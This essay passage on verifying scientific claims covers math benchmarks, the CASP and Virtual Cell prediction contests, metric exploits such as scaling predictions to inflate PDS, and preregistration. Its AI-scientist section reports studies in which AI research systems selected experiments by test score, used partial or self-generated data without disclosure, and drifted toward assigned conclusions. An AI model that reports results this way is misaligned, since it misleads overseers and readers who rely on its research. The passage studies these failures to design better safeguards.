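First Proof's approach may suit only the more routine part of mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, writes that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". He describes his research as looking for the simplest situation in which mathematicians' understanding fails. If people fix every question before an AI system starts work, the system can't get credit for finding a good one.

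First Proof's organizers largely agree. Abouzaid and colleagues say that identifying their lemmas as crucial steps took significant effort, so the AI systems received lemmas that others had already worked to identify. Problem 7 in the second round is an extreme case. Its author, Sucharit Sarkar, considers the object's definition the new idea. He and his collaborators spent two to three hours trying to prove that the object had a certain property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems passed this problem.

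The objection applies to discoveries in which the new statement is itself the result. In other cases, a system given a fixed final question can still invent the steps towards it. Abouzaid and colleagues cite the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman could prove only because William Thurston and Richard Hamilton had developed new ideas. The conjecture was about a century old by then, and fixing its wording would not have prevented any of this work.

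In that case, somebody can still settle the statement after the system has discovered it but before anyone judges the proof. The system first submits its theorem and definitions without the proof. An independent mathematician checks the wording and, if possible, writes a Lean version. Referees or Comparator then examine the proof. As with the challenge file for the unit distance proof, settling the statement late doesn't weaken the proof. But in experiments, data give much less support to a hypothesis that was chosen to fit them.

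But this procedure would have accepted some of the answers that First Proof rejected. The UCLA system's weaker theorem on problem 4 would pass if the system could submit it as its own discovery, and so would a Metropolis–Hastings chain for question 3. Both results are provable and failed only because someone had already asked for something harder. Fixing the statement after discovery therefore protects against a mismatch between the theorem and its proof, but it doesn't stop a system from submitting whatever it can prove.

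The independent mathematician would therefore also have to say, before seeing the proof, whether the statement is new and why anyone would want to know it. First Proof's contributors wrote something similar about their own problems. Such a judgement is less reliable than a question that existed beforehand, and the contributors' estimates of difficulty show how wrong experts can be. A specialist would still have recognised the Metropolis–Hastings chain as worthless, because the recipe works for any distribution.

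Some results answer an existing question and also go beyond it. One of OpenAI's August results concerns Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups are determined by an algebraic object built from them. One pair of different groups with the same object is enough to disprove it, but OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family. The conjecture was stated long before the proof. Sienicki and Sienicki report that a mathematician outside OpenAI, with some help from an AI model, has also found a counterexample. His pair confirms that the conjecture is false but doesn't confirm the infinite family. An auditor can therefore credit OpenAI's model with answering the old question and assess the stronger theorem separately, as a statement that nobody had asked it to prove.

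## Blind prediction contests in biology: CASP and the Virtual Cell Challenge

In experimental science, a measurement can serve as a held-out specification. A laboratory measures something, keeps the result secret and asks others to predict it.

Biologists have used this arrangement since 1994 in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. CASP inspired the Virtual Cell Challenge, which the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, started in 2025 (Arc Institute, *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*). Both contests hid their test data, but predictions with very large errors could still win the first Virtual Cell Challenge.

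### Secret structures and independent assessors

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps explain what the protein does. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes how a round of CASP works:

1. Laboratories tell the organizers about protein structures they have determined but not yet published.
2. The organizers release the amino acid sequences, and research groups submit predicted structures.
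3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures and rank the groups.

CASP (2026), the organizers' guide to the latest round, bars anyone from both competing in a category and assessing it, and forbids participants to contact the assessors directly. Leading predictors can still influence the contest, since its scientific advisory board includes David Baker and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for protein design and structure prediction. But they can't change a protein structure that a laboratory has already measured.

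In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 research groups submitted over 128,000 predictions. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that the 101 experimental targets came from 56 groups in 15 countries, so a leak or mistake at one laboratory would have affected only a few targets.

CASP also makes the problem hard to redefine, because predictors submit the coordinates of atoms and have no definitions to choose, whereas Erdős problem 741 depended on the meaning of "density". If a predictor's model has solved an easier problem, most of the atoms will be in the wrong place when compared with the hidden structure.

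### The GDT_TS score

Assessors still need a rule that turns two structures into a number. The main CASP score for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". It uses one atom from each amino acid, the alpha carbon. Software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as possible and measures how far each predicted atom is from its true position. The unit is the ångström (Å), one ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring alpha carbons are about 3.8 Å apart. If P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions, then

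GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

Suppose the ten atoms of a very short protein are off by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9, 6 and 12 Å. Three are within 1 Å, five within 2 Å, eight within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å, so the score is (30 + 50 + 80 + 90)/4 = 62.5. The real calculation searches for the best overlay separately at each of the four distances, which can raise the score but not lower it.

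An atom that is off by 50 Å lowers the score no more than one that is off by 12 Å, so a loose end of the chain in the wrong place doesn't ruin an otherwise good prediction. But a score of 100 requires every alpha carbon to be within 1 Å of its true position, and no simple transformation of a bad prediction can achieve that. Doubling all the coordinates of even a correct structure would move nearly every atom out of place.

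### From AlphaFold 2 to CASP17

CASP's call for targets dates the first correct predictions of most proteins' overall folds to 2018. Two years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of about 92. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* credits it with largely solving structure prediction for single protein chains, often with accuracy comparable to experiment. The contest made this result easy for outsiders to accept because DeepMind had neither chosen the proteins nor seen their structures. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, also improved greatly in 2022.

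Progress then slowed. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that predictors found the right fold for all single-protein targets in CASP16, but still had trouble with truncated sequences, irregular regions and chains that change shape when they interact with other chains. Predicting protein complexes remained an unsolved problem. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of these targets to high accuracy.

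The organizers focused CASP17, the 2026 round, on the weak areas. They call immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, a "major failure area" for deep learning. Predictions of how small drug-like molecules sit in a protein often fall short of experimental accuracy, especially when databases contain few similar cases. In CASP16, deep learning usually did no better than older methods on RNA and DNA.

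The first news from CASP17 came on 30 November, when Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines and picks among the candidate structures. The information came from the supercomputer centre, which was part of the team. Placings only rank teams against each other. A team could come first in immune complexes while getting most of them wrong, so the placings don't show whether the plateau is over.

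### Targets, rankings and drug binding

CASP's targets depend on what laboratories happen to be working on and on what the organizers request, which for CASP17 included viral proteins, membrane proteins and very large complexes. Proteins whose structures nobody can determine never become targets. The targets are therefore not a random sample of proteins, and an average score from 2026 is not directly comparable with one from 2020.

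The choice of score can also change the ranking. Groups may submit several models of each target. In CASP16, the groups MULTICOM and Kiharalab led on complexes when assessors counted each group's best model, but their lead shrank when assessors counted only the first model submitted. A biologist who needs an unknown structure cannot tell which of several models is best, so the ranking by first models is more useful to that biologist.

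CASP17's assessors could add metrics they considered appropriate. New metrics can address weaknesses that the old scores miss, but the assessors might then decide part of the specification after the predictions arrive. The organizers limit this risk by also applying the previous round's criteria where possible, which shows how much any change affected the results.

A high structural score doesn't establish what a protein does or which drugs it binds. A prediction for a protein of 100 amino acids would have a GDT_TS of 95 if 95 of them were within 1 Å of their true positions and the other five were more than 8 Å off. If those five lined the pocket where a drug attaches, a chemist who designed a drug for the predicted pocket would be working from the wrong shape. The pocket could be wrong even if all 100 alpha carbons were right, because GDT_TS ignores the side chains, the parts of the amino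 acids that often touch the drug.

CASP therefore assesses the binding of small molecules as a separate category. In *Functional relevance of CASP16 nucleic acid predictions as evaluated by structure providers* (Kretsch, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), the laboratories that supplied CASP16's RNA and DNA structures also judged whether the predictions were useful for understanding function. Those laboratories know why they wanted the structures, so they are well placed to say whether a prediction gets the important part right.

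### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

The Virtual Cell Challenge is a contest to predict how a cell responds when biologists turn down one of its genes. Cells copy active genes into RNA, and the amount of RNA from a gene is called its expression. In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists turn down a different gene in each group of cells, then measure the expression of thousands of genes in every cell. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* gives the intended question as whether a computer model can substitute for this experiment well enough to guide biological discovery.

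Arc turned down 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. It gave participants the results for 150 genes. It used another 50 genes for a public leaderboard and the last 100 to decide the final ranking, according to BiopharmaTrend (2025). More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

Three metrics determined the score. For each one, Arc compared a team's result with a baseline that predicts the same average response whichever gene the biologists turn down. The participant lcmchris, in *virtual cell challenge*, gives the baseline values:

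| Metric | What it measures | Perfect value | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average gap between predicted and measured expression across all genes | 0 | 0.027 |
| Differential expression score (DES) | Overlap between the genes that changed in the prediction and in the experiment | 1 | 0.106 |
| Perturbation discrimination score (PDS) | Whether a predicted response is closer to the right gene's measured response than to other genes' | 1 | 0.514 |

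For DES and PDS, a team's points were (result − baseline)/(1 − baseline). For MAE, they were (baseline − result)/baseline. Negative values became zero, and the final score was the average of the three.

The floor at zero made a large difference. Chu's *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* describes an entry with a DES of 0.18, a PDS of 0.56 and an MAE of 0.036. The first two contributed about 0.08 and 0.09 points. The MAE was a third worse than the baseline, so it would have counted as −0.33 without the floor, but it counted as zero. This raised the entry's score from about −0.05 to about 0.06.

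Arc justified the floor in a message that lcmchris quotes, explaining that a model below the baseline on one metric "may still outperform on other metrics". MAE is also a poor guide on its own. The baseline does well on it because cautious predictions avoid large errors, yet a model that gives the same answer for every gene is useless for choosing which gene to study. PDS and DES were supposed to detect such a model, and MAE to detect wild predictions. With the floor in place, a team lost nothing by making its predictions as wild as it liked.

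### Why larger errors could earn a higher score

For each gene, PDS takes the predicted response to turning that gene down and ranks the measured responses for all the genes by their distance from the prediction. The score is 1 if the measured response for that gene is the closest and 0 if it is the farthest, and random guesses average about 0.5.

Suppose an experiment turns down two genes, A and B, one at a time and measures only two other genes. Turning down A raises the expression of both by 4 units, while turning down B raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. A model predicts that turning down A raises both by 1. Arc added up the differences, which puts this prediction 3 + 3 = 6 units from the true response to A and 0 + 1 = 1 unit from the response to B. The prediction looks more like the response to B, so the model's PDS for A is 0.

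Multiplying the prediction by ten puts it 6 + 6 = 12 units from A and 9 + 10 = 19 units from B. This raises the PDS to 1, even though the error has doubled and the prediction contains no new information about cells.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, explain the general case. Let p be the predicted change in one gene's expression and x the measured change. If someone multiplies the prediction by a large number c, the gap is

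|cp − x| = c|p| − x if p is positive, and c|p| + x if p is negative.

The term c|p| is the same for every measured response we compare with the prediction, so only the sign of p affects the ranking. A team can therefore do well by predicting which genes go up and which go down, even if the predicted sizes of those changes are far off.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the PDS depends on the definition of distance. They used measured responses from a different, leukaemia-derived cell line as predictions for the stem cells, for 115 turned-down genes. Under Arc's distance, the PDS was only slightly above 0.5. Under a distance that compares only the direction of the changes, the same predictions scored nearly 0.8. Scaling up the predictions raised the score under Arc's distance too, until it levelled off.

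They object to calling this "hacking", because it follows from the geometry and because the predictions already contained real information about direction. This is a fair defence of their own entry, which scaled its predictions and came third. The scaling brought out information that Arc's metric had hidden, but added none. Anyone comparing a scaled entry with an unscaled one could easily have mistaken the difference in score for better modelling of the biology.

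Other transformations are harder to defend. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports from the contest's chat forum that some of them multiplied scores, and that transformed random data sometimes beat the top models. Lapierre, who came 38th with a simple regression model, writes in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that some leading entries had names such as "Leaderboard Hacker". The public leaderboard didn't reveal the hidden measurements, but it made these transformations easier to find because participants could try one and see whether their score rose.

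The winning entry's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline, and Lapierre notes that this was still the lowest among the top ten. Without the floor, its MAE score would have been below −36, and its average score would have been below −11 even with perfect results on the other two metrics. All of the top 50 entries would have had negative scores.

Arc argues that teams still needed real biological signals to do well on DES and reach the top. The leading methods partly support this, since they used large public datasets and information about the proteins that genes encode. But DES was flawed too. Lapierre split the real cells for each gene into two halves and scored one half as if it were a prediction of the other. Even this real experimental data, which the models were supposed to replace, had a DES of only about 39%. Many of the genes listed as changed were barely expressed, so a stray molecule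 or two could put them on the list.

Lapierre's test needs no AI system, only data that the organizers already have. Before a contest opens, someone could run it and also check how each metric changes when a prediction is ten times too large.

### What Arc changed

Arc corrected two problems during the contest. A coding error made PDS compare the sizes of changes but ignore their direction. When Arc fixed this in early October, the score of one of Chu's entries fell from 9.4 to 5.8 out of 100, though its predictions had not changed. Arc also updated its software to reject submissions if entrants had processed the perturbed cells differently from the unperturbed control cells.

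After the second fix, participants still supplied the control cells as well as the predictions. The software calculated DES by comparing the two, so an answering system could alter part of the data used to score it. Chu found another manipulation that would pass the new check and tried it on the training data. It scored 10.2, although it predicted the same expression for every gene.

Arc kept the floor because it thought a drastic change to the scoring would be unfair once the contest had started, but it added a separate Generalist Prize of $100,000. For this prize, Arc ranked the 50 highest-scoring final entries on seven metrics and averaged the ranks. MAE counted again, because a larger error now lowered an entry's rank. Some of the new metrics were correlations, such as the one *PRiMeFlow* (2026) describes between predicted and observed changes in expression, and multiplying every prediction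 by ten doesn't change a correlation.

The new prize went to Altos Labs, a biotechnology company that was not among the top three teams. Keeping the old rules for the old prize and creating a new prize for the new rules was a good solution, and it gives outsiders two rankings to compare. It is similar to correcting a faulty formal statement in a benchmark only in the next release. But adding metrics can introduce new faults. Turbine, a company that took part, found in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that one of the four added metrics was "unexpectedly generous" to predictions that describe only the average cell.

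The changes for the second contest were larger. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that a narrow scoring function "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". For 2026, Arc used six metrics in the ranking, provided no training set, and tested the models on six cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final ranking. Participants saw only the unperturbed cells and a list of genes to turn down. This task is closer to what biologists need, because many kinds of human cell are difficult or impossible to perturb in a laboratory.

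Illumina, a company that makes DNA sequencing machines, announced that it had won against about 1,500 competitors. It used its own collection of experiments in more than 200 cell lines. The rules allowed any training data, so an auditor would need to check whether that collection includes perturbations of the six test lines or their close relatives. Arc can keep its own measurements secret, but it can't stop a company with a laboratory from making similar ones. Illumina's statement that its predictions matched the experiments most closely compares it only with other entrants, as the CASP17 placings do. The statement would be more informative if Illumina's score were also compared with the score of a repeated experiment.

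### Hidden data with the wrong metric

The stem cell data in the 2025 contest remained a proper held-out specification. Teams improved their scores without seeing it because the metric misspecified the question Arc wanted to ask. Hiding the data prevents a system from copying the answer, but someone still has to check that only a good answer can get a high score.

This was easier for CASP. When the contest began, biologists already agreed that they wanted to know where a protein's atoms are, and GDT_TS measures distances between atoms. Chu points out that distances between lists of 18,000 expression values have no such consistent meaning. Lapierre doubts that biologists have even agreed on what a virtual cell is for. Someone who wants to turn skin cells into stem cells may care only whether the cell changes type, and a cell can reach the same state through different changes in expression.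 If Lapierre is right, part of the intended question is unsettled, and no metric would satisfy everyone.

One safeguard is a second metric that somebody else chooses and keeps secret until the predictions are in, so that teams can't tune their predictions to it. A model that has captured how cells respond should do reasonably well on any sensible measure, whereas one that depends on a quirk of PDS should score much worse. A second assay, meaning a different laboratory measurement on the same cells, would be even better. For example, if a model predicts that turning down a gene triggers a stress response, a laboratory could check whether the cells stop dividing. Scaling up the RNA predictions would not improve the result of that check.

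The secrecy has costs:

- **Fewer people check the metric.** Participants discovered the weaknesses of PDS and DES because Arc had published the formulas and the code. A secret metric could have similar faults, and nobody outside would notice until it had affected the results.
- **The organizers could choose it after seeing the entries.** This would resemble outcome switching in a clinical trial. They can prevent it by publishing an encrypted description beforehand, as First Proof did with its solutions.
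- **It may test something nobody asked for.** A team that predicted RNA accurately would have reason to complain about losing points for cell division.
- **It works only once.** After the results come out, everyone knows the metric. Hidden measurements wear out in the same way, and Arc has now released the complete 2025 dataset, including the final test genes.

A second assay is also expensive, since the cells have to be perturbed and measured again. Organizers could limit the cost by testing only the leading entries on a few genes. So that no team loses a prize over a rule it had never seen, they could award the prize on the published metrics and report the hidden result beside it. An auditor would still learn whether the winning model's advantage extends beyond the metrics it was trained to score well on.

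### Designs that an outside laboratory tests

For some questions, a laboratory can directly measure the property people care about. In a 2026 contest run by OpenADMET, participants predicted how strongly 750 compounds block four liver enzymes that break down drugs. The organizers withheld the measurements until the contest closed, according to the winning company, Inductive (2026). Chemists already use this measurement to avoid dangerous drug interactions, so it needs less interpretation than a distance between expression profiles, although it doesn't show what happens in a patient.

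When an AI system designs something new, there is no existing measurement to hide, but an outside laboratory can choose the assay in advance, make the designs and test them. The AIntibody contest did this for antibodies, proteins that attach to a specific target. Aureka (2026), which won one of the three tasks, describes the arrangement in a press release. The target was the part of the coronavirus spike protein that attaches to human cells. Teams had 14 days for each task, and in the task Aureka won they could submit at most ten antibody sequences. The organizers then produced all the antibodies, 511 in total from 29 organizations, and tested them under identical conditions.

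Aureka's best design had an affinity of 94.7 picomolar, the concentration at which half of the target molecules have an antibody attached. A lower figure means tighter binding. The company calls this a roughly 2,000-fold improvement on the starting antibody, which implies that the starting antibody's affinity was about 190 nanomolar. The limit of ten sequences makes the result more impressive, because a team that could test thousands of designs might find a good one largely by luck. The company also could not pick a favourable assay.

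The assay measured binding and some properties that matter for manufacturing a drug, so it does not show that the antibody would protect anyone from the virus. The spike protein is also among the most studied proteins, and the organizers supplied screening data. Aureka argues that this makes the test harder, since every competitor had the same advantages. Those shared advantages do make it harder to rank highly, but a design for a little-known target might turn out much worse.

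A laboratory test can also support a narrower claim than the one announced. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its models could design proteins using only reasoning and code, without specialized biology models. In tests with Onava, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. But specialized models had helped supply the amino acid sequences and select the candidates for testing. The laboratory results are therefore evidence about GPT-6.2 working with those models. The claim that it can design proteins without them rests on OpenAI's computational tests. To judge the binding results, an auditor would need to know how many designs Onava tested, who decided what counted as binding, and whether they decided before the measurements came in.

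## Preregistration in clinical trials, psychology and AI-run studies

An outside laboratory can choose the test for an AI-designed protein, but in most experiments the researchers who make a claim also decide what to measure and how to analyse it. Preregistration lets them keep both roles but requires them to publish their plan before they know the results. An interested party still writes the specification, so the protection comes from the timing.

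Chance makes a free choice of outcome dangerous. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a team measures ten independent outcomes with a test that wrongly reports an effect 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If a treatment has no effect, a trial that tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If the team presents the successful outcome as the one it had planned to test, readers will assume that the risk was 5%. This is *outcome switching*, in which the team replaces the declared outcome with one that gave a better result. Researchers can also vary the analysis, for example by excluding some participants, until the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) falls below 0.05. Searching for a low p-value in this way is known as p-hacking.

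### Preregistration and registered reports

A preregistered study has four steps:

1. The researchers write down their hypothesis, the primary outcome that will decide it, any secondary outcomes, the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical tests.
2. They submit the plan to a public registry, which records the date. For clinical trials, the University of Melbourne's *Preregistering Research* says the registration should be available before the first participant enrols.
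3. They collect the data and run the planned analysis.
4. They report every planned outcome and label whatever they changed or added.

A registered report adds peer review between the first and third steps. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that researchers send a journal their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the final paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals have adopted it. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces an earlier prototype to a parapsychology journal of the mid-1970s.

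| What researchers could otherwise do | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the main outcome after seeing the results | Readers can detect it by comparing the plan with the paper | The editor has to approve any change to the plan |
| Try many analyses and report the best | Readers can detect it if the plan is specific enough | Reviewers can insist on a specific analysis in advance |
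| Leave a disappointing result unpublished | The registry entry remains, but nobody has to publish a paper | The journal has already agreed to publish |
| Write a vague or badly designed plan | Nothing prevents it | Reviewers can reject the plan or ask for a better one |

### Outcome switching in five medical journals

A registry entry deters outcome switching only if somebody compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. All five endorsed CONSORT, a standard that requires researchers to report each planned outcome and to declare and explain any changes. For each trial, the team found the latest list of outcomes dated before the trial began and looked for each outcome in the published report. The team counted an openly declared change as correct reporting.

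The papers correctly reported 76% of the trials' 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of more than five per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies in 58 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs, and the *New England Journal* said it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report. The time stamps let anyone establish what the researchers had planned, but the editors often declined to enforce the plans.

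These figures measure departures from the plan rather than bias. Goldacre and colleagues did not test whether the new outcomes were more favourable than the missing ones. They cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined this question and found that switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials. They also added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol and disclosed this in their paper, as CONSORT requires.

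### Heart trials before and after registration

If researchers used to pick their best outcome, positive results should have become rarer once they had to declare a primary outcome in public. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this change in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

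| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have presented that measure as their main outcome, about half would have looked positive, almost as large a share as among the earlier trials. This is the best evidence in the study that declaring the outcome in advance mattered.

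Kaplan and Irvin caution that they cannot show registration caused the decline. Routine heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a further benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Their list of trials suggests another explanation. About half of the early trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, while most later ones counted deaths, heart attacks or strokes. A drug can improve the first kind without affecting the second.

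"Registered" also means only that a trial was in the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, before its results came out. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry. Many of those teams probably registered after their trials had started, though they may not have seen the results yet.

Null results are common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 such trials, or 28%. The 8% in Kaplan and Irvin's later group is lower, but that group has only 25 trials, and the difference could partly reflect which treatments the institute chose to test.

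### Fewer positive results in psychology

Psychologists took up preregistration after Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show people can see into the future. According to *Study preregistration*, critics attributed his results to selective analysis and reporting, then pointed out that much of mainstream psychology used similar methods.

*Preregistration in practice* reports that Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary psychology papers. Two other comparisons, which combined registered reports with simpler preregistrations, found smaller gaps of 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%.

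A short calculation shows why 96% is suspicious. A study's power is the probability that it detects a real effect, and researchers often aim for 80%. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had 80% power, 80% of results would be positive. If half of the hypotheses were true, the expected share would be

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%,

which is close to the figure for registered reports. To reach 96% without any selection, psychologists would have to test almost nothing but true hypotheses with extremely powerful studies. Selective analysis or selective publication is a much more plausible explanation.

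The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap registered reports caused, because nobody assigned researchers to a format at random. Researchers may choose a registered report when they expect a null result or want to repeat a doubtful experiment. Careful researchers may also prefer the format, and their ordinary papers might have had fewer false positives too. Even a randomized comparison of how often each format reports positive results wouldn't separate the effect of more honest analysis from the effect of journals agreeing to publish null results.

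Psychologists also depart from their plans. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) checked 27 early studies that had received a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans without deviation, and only one of the other 25 disclosed all its deviations. Some of the undisclosed changes may have been sensible, but a reader who trusted the badge would not have known about them.

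### AI scientist systems and their choice of results

AI systems face the same choices when they run a study. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that use language models to carry out a research project and write the paper. The researchers made up a classification task so that neither program could have learned the answers in training.

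Luo and colleagues gave AI systems a task with two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one measure looked worse. A system trying to make its results look good would report only the better one. Agent Laboratory's choice instead depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When one particular measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure looked worse. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used alternatives, such as one it had devised itself. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but an auditor would still have received an answer to a different question from the one specified.

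Another experiment mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%, but several runs of The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100%. The system had sometimes used only part of the data or generated its own, and the finished paper did not always mention this.

The clearest problem was selecting experiments after seeing their test scores. Each system produces several candidate experiments and picks one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave the systems five candidates and swapped their test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0% before the swap, and Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A test score used to choose a candidate is no longer an unbiased estimate of its performance, because the winning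 score is partly luck.

These systems used older language models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. In a newer experiment, reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a subtler form of selection. They gave AI agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The prompts differed only in a short paragraph that assigned each agent a view for or against immigration. Every agent was told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

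In the first round, the two groups got almost identical results. The results diverged as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and the final choice widened the gap. For instance, when the first models linked immigration to lower support, an anti-immigration agent accepted the finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and changed the model. The final gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views who analysed the same data.

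The gap shrank but did not disappear when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that no real relationship remained. They repeated the experiment on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight, and again found gaps between the groups. A gap also remained when they specified in advance which quantity all the agents had to estimate. Preregistering only the quantity is therefore not enough, because an agent can still choose the sample, the control variables and the model.

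Reading the final reports would have revealed little. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports across the four questions. In a sample of 40 reports, a majority of human experts reached the same verdict on 78%.

Whether language models search for significant results also depends on how people ask. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) mentions evidence that coding agents may refuse to p-hack until someone rephrases the request. The paper describes an AI assistant for A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of a product on different users. One person asked the assistant to look for valid reasons to remove a particular date from the data. Anyone who makes that request after seeing the results is choosing the data to fit a conclusion, even though the wording sounds careful.

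An agent's report can also change while its analysis stays the same. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post that summarizes other people's research, describes a test in which a prompt that favoured the hypothesis raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%, even though the agents ran the same statistics. A preregistration therefore needs to state both the test to run and the result that would count against the hypothesis.

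### Registering a plan after a 15-minute analysis

Each run in the immigration experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Someone could let an agent try 100 analyses, turn the best one into a plan, register the plan and rerun the analysis the same afternoon. The registry would correctly show that the plan came before the reported run, but it would have no record of the 100 earlier analyses.

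Seeing the results before registering a plan is much harder in a clinical trial, because the patients' outcomes don't exist yet. A time stamp is therefore good evidence that the plan came first only if the researchers couldn't access the data at the time. Encrypting the plan, as First Proof did with its solutions, proves when the text existed but not what the researchers had already seen. When analyses take little effort, researchers can also register 20 plans and later mention only the one that worked, which readers can detect only if they can search the registry for the others.

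The problem is worst when a language model supplies the data. Researchers use models to label thousands of texts, then test hypotheses on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that choosing the right model and prompt could produce a false positive in about 70% of cases, even when the choice was limited to the seven best models it tested. Researchers can try these combinations before preregistering the one that gives the result they want.

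*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to make such data unavailable when researchers register a study. They register the prompts, the settings, the statistical test and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the study on the first qualifying model that a developer releases afterwards. Because that model isn't available at registration, nobody outside the developer can have tuned the prompts to it.

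Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated. They took the answer to be zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 prompts and settings on successive models and counted a "hack" when a model reported at least 3% AI-generated reviews or at least 53% lower-calorie second days. The next model did not repeat the hack in 17 of 23 review cases and 32 of 44 diet cases.

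They also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok.

Many of the hacks in the diet result could have been luck, because a fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. In the researchers' table, roughly a quarter of all combinations of model and settings crossed the 53% threshold. A setting that had worked on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so the protocol left a dishonest researcher almost no advantage from tuning. A stricter threshold is still needed to keep ordinary false alarms rare.

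Waiting for the next model would have taken about two weeks on average in the period studied. The method helps only if the model produces the measurements. If an agent only analyses an existing survey, a newer agent will get the same survey, and whoever wrote the plan may already know what is in it.

### Preregistration schemes for AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for studies in which AI agents are the participants. Besides the usual hypotheses and tests, researchers record the complete prompts, the model version and the access date, since a company may change a model without changing its name. They must also declare that data collection hasn't begun, although the declaration doesn't prove this.

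Four AI research projects from August to October 2026 show how preregistration can work in practice and where it leaves gaps.

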